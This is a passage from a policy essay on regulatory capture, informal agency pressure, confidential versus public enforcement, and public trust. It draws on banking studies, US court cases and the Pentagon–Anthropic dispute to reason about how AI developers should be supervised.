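The researchers found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient in the hope of getting industry jobs. Examiners were more lenient where local unemployment was high and where the state agency had less money and fewer trained staff. So officials can be lenient because they care about local jobs, even if no company offers them anything, and a ban on moving to industry would not prevent that. This should worry anyone who relies on California or Ireland to oversee companies that employ many people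 there.

Research on the revolving door also gives Beim's theory little support. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected about 34,000 careers from CVs that current and former bank regulators had posted on a networking site. They found that more regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, whereas fewer should have left if leniency earned them jobs. They think that companies pay for knowledge of the rules, which gives regulators a different bad incentive, to make the rules complicated. They concede that their test is rough. A wave of enforcement orders also creates work for people who know how to satisfy them, and a CV does not show how its owner treated a future employer.

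Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied financial firms that hired former regulators as executives between 2001 and 2015. Share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent when the hires were announced, which could mean that investors expected either favours or expertise. The firms then became safer. They borrowed less, and the firm-specific part of their share-price swings fell by about 7.5 percent. Shive and Forster found little evidence of lighter enforcement in the two years before or after the hire. But they could count only public enforcement, so they would have missed the easiest favour for an examiner to grant, which is not writing a private notice.

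AI officials may have stronger revolving-door incentives than bank examiners. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) reports that only 128 of 495 people who moved to large American companies stayed in the sector where they had worked before. The share was higher in finance and defence. An official who specialises in testing the most advanced models has only a handful of potential private employers in that field, and the AI Office oversees nearly all of them.

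Frequent contact between companies and officials does not prove capture. In *Informational Lobbying and Regulatory Enforcement*, Papadimitri and Wohlschlegel (2024) studied 173 large American bank groups. Lobbying was associated with fewer enforcement actions against the banks of well-governed groups, but more against those of badly governed groups. If lobbying simply bought leniency, it should have helped the badly governed groups too. The pattern is consistent with officials learning from these contacts and directing their effort accordingly, though other research on bank lobbying points more toward an exchange of favours.

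### Who wants strict supervision?

Tarullo thinks the larger problem is political. Most regulation has an organised group on each side, such as employers and workers, or polluters and their neighbours. But in good times almost nobody wants banks to lend less. Borrowers want credit now, and insured depositors will get their money back even if the bank fails.

His best example is from January 2006, when US regulators proposed guidance to restrain risky lending on commercial property. Banks objected, and so did members of Congress from both parties, who complained at a hearing that September that the guidance would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many after heavy losses on such loans. The chief examiner of national banks said in 2009 that it was hard to tell people to stop lending at the height of a boom.

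The state examiners in the rotation study were lenient in hard times, when strictness might have led to local job losses. Together with Tarullo's account, this suggests that strict supervision may be popular only right after a crisis.

His argument fits only some AI risks. Parents, artists, privacy groups and rival companies all want stricter rules for some AI products, and such pressure helped bring about the changes to Grok. These groups form around harms that people can see. Weak security around an unreleased model has no victims until something goes wrong, while the developer's customers want the next model as soon as possible. After the hacking incidents of 2026, the main public demand for tougher EU enforcement was the November open letter, which only a few small organisations backed. The politics of the risks that most need officials inside the company are much like those of banking.

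### In defence of agency threats

The Segarra recordings also contain a hint of overreach, though Segarra thought the New York Fed team was too timid. Silva, who led the team, told colleagues that the Fed's general counsel had "reined me in" because the counsel did not want the Fed to assert powers it lacked. Silva considered the Goldman deal legal, but he still wanted the bank to leave a meeting unsure what the Fed thought of it. "I want to keep them nervous," he said.

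Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, defended some pressure of this kind in *Agency Threats* (2011). When a technology or business model is new and the facts keep changing, a binding rule may be wrong by the time it takes effect. A speech, warning letter or private meeting lets an agency influence companies while it learns, and the agency can easily drop a mistaken idea. Wu thought informal threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

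Derek Bambauer, another law professor, was much more critical of official pressure on internet companies in *Against Jawboning* (2015). He objected that officials make threats at or beyond the edge of their authority, where they could not win in court. Internet companies are easy targets because they earn very little from any one user's post and will usually delete it rather than fight. The user loses the most and has no say in the matter.

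Wu's argument depends on uncertainty about the facts, and Bambauer's on limits to the agency's power. A private request that a developer test agents on networks cut off from the internet fits Wu's defence well, even though it's unclear whether the AI Act covers such tests. The burden falls on the developer, which can object. A private request that a chatbot stop discussing a politician is the kind of pressure Bambauer feared, even if the technology is new.

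### What the Supreme Court decided in 2024

The US Supreme Court dealt with two such disputes within a month of each other. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the gun-rights group sued Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. According to the NRA, after a 2018 school shooting she privately told the insurer Lloyd's that her department would be less interested in its unrelated breaches of insurance law if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The department also published letters urging banks and insurers to consider how doing business with gun groups might harm their reputations.

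The Court ruled unanimously that the NRA's account, if true, described a violation of its First Amendment right to free speech. Officials may criticise a group, try to persuade companies to drop it, and enforce insurance law, but they may not threaten enforcement to make a company punish someone else's speech. An appeals court later held that Vullo was immune from the suit because the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The same department will oversee AI developers under New York's RAISE Act.

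In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and the 2020 election. The Court held, by six votes to three, that they had no right to sue because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removal of their posts, or that this was likely to happen again. The Court did not decide whether the pressure was lawful.

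*Murthy* makes private overreach difficult to challenge, because an injured outsider has to prove what happened in conversations between officials and a company. A user whose chatbot stops answering questions on some subject would have the same trouble. Officials sometimes supply the proof themselves. In October 2025 the US attorney general, Pam Bondi, said her department had demanded that Apple remove ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of immigration agents, and that Apple had done so. The app's developer sued.

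### The dispute over debanking

The longest-running argument about overreach through private pressure concerns "debanking", which means closing or refusing accounts for lawful customers. Critics say American bank supervisors used confidential pressure to cut off businesses they disliked. They cite Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department programme from 2013 that investigated banks handling payments for payday lenders and others. More recently, they have pointed to the treatment of cryptocurrency businesses.

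In 2022 and 2023 the FDIC sent about two dozen banks private letters asking them to pause or not expand their crypto activities. The crypto exchange Coinbase sued to obtain the letters, and the agency released many more documents in February 2025. The documents show that the FDIC did pressure banks, but not that the pressure was improper, because supervisors are supposed to ask questions about a risky new business. Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, depended heavily on crypto customers.

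Banks also close accounts for their own reasons, such as low profits or suspected money laundering. Customers cannot tell whether a bank acted for such reasons or under pressure from supervisors, because examiners' findings are confidential. This secrecy makes it impossible to clear honest supervisors or catch abusive ones.

In 2025 bank regulators stopped examining banks for "reputation risk", a vague category that critics blamed for pressure on banks to drop customers. That August President Trump ordered the regulators to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics or lawful business. The order may stop some abuses, but it also gives supervisors a new reason to press banks about their choice of customers.

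### The Defense Department and Anthropic

The conflict between the US Defense Department and Anthropic began as a contract negotiation. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. The two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

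In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and labelled it a supply chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on Pentagon work. Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal provisions.

The courts reached opposite results on the two designations. In August a federal judge in California found one illegal and called it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic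 a supply chain risk*). Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review.

The department was acting as a customer, not a safety regulator, and it wanted fewer restrictions on a model. But it made a private demand and then imposed a public penalty. A customer can stop buying, which here would have cost Anthropic at most the rest of one contract. The label has a wider effect because it also affects what other companies may use. The two rulings concern different laws, so both could stand, and whether the department overreached depends partly on which provision is being considered.

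Anthropic could go to court because the department had taken formal, public action. If the company had accepted the terms in private, no judge would have examined them, and voters might never have known about the disagreement. But a public penalty can still be unfair, and the California judge found that the government had used a public designation to punish Anthropic for its public criticism. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon have also seen how a company can be penalized for refusing its terms, and they would still have some reason to fear refusing even if Anthropic later won.

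### Does publicity cure capture?

Publicity makes officials more active. American bank regulators issued more orders, and issued them sooner, after the 1989 law required them to publish those orders. But published orders don't reveal the cases a regulator dropped, which is where capture would show up.

Publication also does little if nobody reads the document. Beim's team wrote frankly because they expected their report to stay secret. A commission investigating the financial crisis released it in 2011 among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed. After the Segarra recordings reached a national radio audience in September 2014, a Senate committee held a hearing within two months.

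Public attention is a poor guide to where the danger is. The research on the 1989 law found that bank regulators moved faster where more people read newspapers. An AI regulator that follows the news will act quickly on a chatbot's shocking messages to a child, but may be slow to act on a developer's poor security because there is no transcript for reporters to quote.

Officials can also use publicity for their own purposes. The complaint by Pieces Technologies about the Texas press release is a mild example. An elected official can gain from announcing a case against a famous AI company even if it later fails, as long as the announcement gets more coverage than the outcome.

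To guard against both faults, legislators would do better to let somebody outside the agency see how officials use their discretion than to reduce it. The pollution inspectors in Gujarat found the worst offenders largely because they could choose where to go.

### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy for capture gives a group such as a trade union the regulator's information, a place in negotiations and the right to sue. The group could then see if the regulator ignored an evasion, and a regulator that the company had won over could not stop the group from going to court.

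They expected the company to try to win over the group as well, so they proposed making the group's position contestable: a rival could take it by showing that the current group had grown too friendly with the company. They recognised that a zealous group might reject every compromise and ruin the cooperation that makes private dealing worthwhile.

The EU's AI Act contains only a weak version of this. The panel of scientists that can warn the AI Office of a systemic risk does not take part in the Office's dialogues with developers and cannot take a developer to court. Its members serve as experts and do not represent the people a model might harm. The Act's advisory forum includes civil society groups, but it gives general advice and doesn't see case files.

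A fuller version could give one seat to a consumer organisation, or to an association of businesses that build on developers' models, for a fixed term of two or three years. The group's representatives would read incident reports and test results on the regulator's premises, after staff had removed details of flaws that hackers could still use. The representatives would need technical help from people who do not depend on the developers for money or work, and few such people are available.

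The main drawback is that companies become less candid, because another reader could leak their reports. Suppose the third party adds a one-in-ten chance that a company's confidential report becomes public. In the earlier example, reporting then costs the company an extra €3 million on average, and the threshold for coming forward rises from 20 to 26 percent. That increase is modest, but it grows quickly if the third party keeps secrets badly.

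Officials could also avoid the group by doing the real bargaining in phone calls before the official meeting. The right to sue matters most in that case, because the group can use it without the regulator's cooperation, as the NAACP has done over xAI's gas turbines.

A safety group would probably notice a regulator that was too soft, but it might support one that exceeded its powers. The union in Ayres and Braithwaite's example would have the same bias. A civil liberties organisation would be more likely to object if officials asked a developer to change what its model says about politics. An AI regulator that can press companies on both safety and speech would therefore need at least two outside groups involved, and they would often disagree.

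## Public trust

Most people will learn about enforcement from the news, if they hear of it at all, even if a consumer group reads a regulator's files on their behalf. The same news can affect their opinions of the company, the regulator and the technology differently. A reader who learned in 2024 that Italy had fined OpenAI €15 million might have thought worse of OpenAI and better of the Italian regulator, while another might have decided that no chatbot was safe to use.

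### Trust that a regulator has not earned

A regulator that works in secret can keep the public's confidence while it is failing. Trust in the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank in 2022 was misplaced, but confidentiality rules hid this until the bank collapsed. Whether a rise or fall in trust is good therefore depends on how well the regulator is doing its job.

Suppose that 70 percent of regulators are diligent and the rest are lax, and that the public cannot tell which is which. In any given year, a diligent regulator has an 80 percent chance of publicly sanctioning some company, and a lax one has a 20 percent chance. Someone who sees a sanction should put the chance that the regulator is diligent at about 90 percent, or at about 37 percent if they see none all year. If every regulator works in secret, the estimate stays at 70 percent.

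Average trust is 70 percent under both systems, because publicity only shifts trust from lax regulators to diligent ones. A poll could therefore find no difference between a secretive system and an open one, even though people in the open system would know much better which regulators to rely on. Real people revise their opinions less neatly than this example assumes, and some officials publicise weak cases to look busy. Still, a regulator deciding whether to publish should consider whether doing so will help people judge how far to rely on it, as well as whether it will raise trust.

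### A regulator that announced its own failure

One experiment used a real case involving the AFM, which regulates Dutch financial markets. In 2014 the AFM announced that banks had to review complex interest-rate contracts they had sold to smaller businesses and compensate the customers. The banks made serious mistakes in the review, and the AFM admitted that it had not supervised them rigorously enough. In June 2016 it published a press release about an independent report that harshly criticized its conduct.

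In *Breaking bad news without breaking trust*, Grimmelikhuijsen, De Vries and Zijlstra (2018) used their advance knowledge of the press release date to survey members of the AFM's consumer panel five days before the release and again two days after it. In total, 564 people answered both surveys. In the second survey, the researchers randomly gave people the press release, one of three critical news articles, or nothing to read.

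On a five-point scale, ratings of the AFM's competence fell by 0.22 among people who read nothing, probably because more than half the panel had already seen the news. They fell by 0.26 among those who read the press release and by about 0.5 among those who read any of the articles. Reading an article therefore lowered ratings by roughly 0.3 points more than reading nothing, while the press release had almost no further effect. Neither significantly changed people's views of whether the AFM was honest or cared about the public.

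The AFM issued the press release itself, apologized in it and emphasized future improvements, so the study cannot show which of these limited the loss of trust. The panel was 81 percent male, with an average age of 61, and about half its members invested in the stock market. One of the three researchers worked for the AFM. The error was technical and did no visible harm to the public, and the researchers expect that a health inspectorate whose mistake led to deaths might lose much more trust.

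The result is encouraging for regulators that want to be open about their mistakes. It is less reassuring for everyone else, because people who read only the regulator's account of the failure thought better of the regulator than people who read a journalist's account. If the journalists were right, the press release preserved some undeserved confidence in the AFM.

### When somebody else uncovers the secret

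There is much less evidence on what happens when a regulator is caught hiding something. Ratings of the AFM's competence fell, but it kept its reputation for honesty. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues think a scandal about integrity would probably damage the other ratings too, and a cover-up is that kind of scandal.

In the example above, suppose that both kinds of regulator have embarrassing failures equally often, but a diligent one hides them one time in ten and a lax one six times in ten. Someone who learns that a regulator hid a failure should lower their probability that it is diligent from 70 percent to 28 percent. They should also reconsider the regulator's earlier silences, which had seemed to mean that nothing was wrong.

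What the secrecy concealed also matters. When reporters revealed in April 2026 that Apple had privately threatened to remove Grok from its store, readers learned that Apple had done more than they knew. The secret agreement that protected Jeffrey Epstein hid leniency, and silence about the Medicare breach left patients unaware of a possible risk. Discoveries like the last two probably do more harm to trust, though this is an inference, not a measured effect.

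The closest evidence concerns private disputes. *Settlementality* (Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship, 2024) cites a study of secret settlements in sexual harassment cases. Respondents had mixed views but were somewhat more likely to reject secrecy than to endorse it.

### Do fines make people trust the regulator?

*Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, 2019), a Dutch experiment, found that publishing regulators' decisions raised trust overall, though by different amounts in different fields. Participants read about an agency that first gave an offender advice and time to improve, then imposed a penalty when the offence continued. On average, they found the decision to give advice less acceptable than the decision to impose a penalty. This sequence follows the enforcement pyramid, so regulators that use it may have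 to explain the mild first step to the public.

A larger experiment found weaker effects. *Does enforcement style influence citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Aleksovska and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 5,765 people in Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Israel, the Netherlands and Norway. Each person read three invented cases, in which a vegetable grower used too much of a toxic pesticide, a bank failed to spot money laundering, and hackers stole patients' records from a hospital's unsecured server. Some people learned only what the relevant regulator does, while others also learned how it responded.

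Overall, people who read about a regulator's response trusted the regulator no more than people who did not. A high fine raised trust by only 0.14 points on a seven-point scale compared with a formal warning that a fine might follow, and by only 0.07 in the hospital case, the closest of the three to AI. A strict reading of the rules raised trust by 0.13 points compared with a flexible one. Letting the company explain itself first made no consistent difference. The researchers had expected the public to want tough enforcement, as it often does for street crime, and concluded that trust depends less on toughness than they had thought.

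Everyone in the experiment who read about a warning knew that the regulator had issued it. The experiment therefore compared a mild public response with a harsh one and did not directly test private pressure. The cases were also fictional, and people gave their answers minutes after reading them. A regulator should not expect to win much public trust by replacing warnings with fines, but the experiment gives it no reason to hide its warnings or fines.

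Publishing sanctions can also backfire. In *Naming without shaming*, Van Erp (2011) studied this practice in Dutch financial markets. Naming offenders deterred other firms among financial intermediaries, which sell financial products on behalf of others, but had much less deterrent effect in the capital market. Publication still weakened the impact of enforcement in both. In the capital market, it made offences look less serious and contributed to an image of the regulator as powerless. The intermediaries felt stigmatised, and some responded with defiance.

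Part of the trouble was that the notices offered technical guidance without explaining why the conduct was wrong. Van Erp suggests that publication could guide firms better if it carried a moral message. *Messy Business* (van Erp, 2013) shows that newspapers did not supply one, treating financial offences as a grey area and often as a power struggle between the firm and the regulator. These case studies of firms and news coverage do not measure public trust. But a fine under the AI Act will probably be technical, and the developer will probably contest it, which would invite the same kind of coverage.

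### How people judge a company that settles

Companies often settle without admitting anything, but the public tends to assume they did what they were accused of. In *Perceptions of Settlement* (2022), Bregant, Robbennolt and Winship had 265 Americans each read one of five invented news stories about a settlement, including one about an accountant whom the Securities and Exchange Commission accused of insider trading. On average, participants rated the defendants' responsibility at 5.02 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral. In a separate experiment about an injury claim, participants held a defendant who settled about as responsible as one whom a jury had found liable. So many people who read about Pieces Technologies' settlement with Texas probably did not believe the company's denial of wrongdoing.

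In *Public Perceptions of Corporate Criminal Sanctions*, Kim (2020) surveyed 801 Americans and 577 South Koreans about an invented company that had either pleaded guilty or signed a non-prosecution agreement. The offence, fine and monitor were the same in both cases. Among the Americans, the company that signed the agreement scored 1.7 percentage points better on favourability and 0.9 points better on whether people would remain customers. Both differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the Korean results were similar. This fits Alexander and Arlen's argument that a conviction adds little reputational damage once outsiders know the facts.

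When the story said that executives were guilty and not the company, Americans rated the company 5.8 points better on favourability and 9.6 points better on future custom. Koreans made no such distinction. Kim recruited the Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. What people say about boycotting an imaginary company may not match what they do.

Some legal scholars argue that lenient deals undermine public confidence in the justice system. St-Georges, Arel-Bundock and colleagues (2023) test part of this claim in *Jobs and Punishment*. They asked 2,000 American adults about a company that prosecutors had strong evidence against, and that would go bankrupt if convicted. Prosecutors offered to drop the case in return for a large fine. Support for the deal averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. It rose by 0.8 if four managers would also face criminal charges, but by only 0.25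 if the deal saved 5,000 jobs instead of 100.

People may tolerate these deals more than the critics assume, as long as somebody faces charges. But respondents were told that the deal would save innocent workers' jobs, which makes it easier to support, and they were asked about one deal, not about their trust in prosecutors. The scholars' claim therefore remains unproven. The finding is still awkward for AI regulators, since the AI Act's fines for model developers fall on companies, not their managers.

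The public may not want every settlement published. Bregant and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 1,005 US adults in May 2022. Only 32 percent agreed that "the details of a settlement should be made public", while 38 percent disagreed and the rest were neutral. About 59 percent thought a settlement between two parties was nobody else's business. Yet 39 percent agreed that wrongdoers escape justice when disputes settle, while 27 percent disagreed, and just over half wanted judges to write and approve settlements. The questions concerned disputes in general, so many people may have been thinking of a divorce or a car accident. They might well want to know the terms of a settlement between a regulator and an AI company such as OpenAI.

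### Confidence in those who oversee AI

Surveys in the United States show low public confidence in both the government and companies on AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Sixty-two percent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly. Fifty-eight percent worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21 percent worried more that it would go too far.

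A Pew survey of 25 countries in early 2025 asked whether people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent did. Americans were almost evenly split, with 44 percent trusting the United States and 47 percent not. American trust appears higher than in the first survey, but the questions were worded differently, and a person can trust a country more than its government. The presidency had also changed hands between the surveys. The median share who trusted the EU to regulate AI was 53 percent, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China.

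Neither survey included a question on whether regulators should press companies in private or punish them in public. Someone who lacks confidence in the government might want heavier fines, or might think officials cannot impose them sensibly. But the fear that the government will do too little suggests that many Americans would take a regulator's silence for inaction. Both surveys were conducted before the hacking incidents of 2026, so they cannot show how the Hugging Face break-in changed opinions.

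### Whether frequent sanctions make an industry look out of control

If a regulator publishes every sanction, people might decide that the whole industry is lawless, and then avoid safe products or conclude that the regulator has lost control. The counterargument is that sanctions show that somebody is enforcing the rules, and an industry with no sanctions may have no working regulator.

Both effects are possible because a reader learns from a fine that a company broke the rules and that the regulator caught it. People who had assumed that companies mostly obey will be more surprised by the violation and may trust the industry less, while those who had assumed that companies usually get away with violations will be more surprised that the regulator caught one. Given how little confidence Americans reported in AI companies, many of them may already be in the second group.

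The limited evidence gives little support to the fear that publicity damages public trust. In the six-country experiment, news of enforcement neither raised nor lowered trust in regulators overall. Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman (2023), in *Regulators as guardians of trust?*, found that when regulators published information about companies, trust in the regulated sector rose modestly in some circumstances. But repeated fines could affect trust differently from a single notice, and a strict AI regulator might fine the same few companies month after month.

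The small number of developers makes this harder for AI than for banking. Ten public orders a year would affect about one in 400 American banks, but ten fines among the 30 or so model developers that the Commission questioned in August 2026 could affect a third of them. A regulator can put the fines in perspective by also publishing how many companies it checked and how many it found in order. But if a third of developers are breaking the law, people have good reason to lose confidence in the industry.
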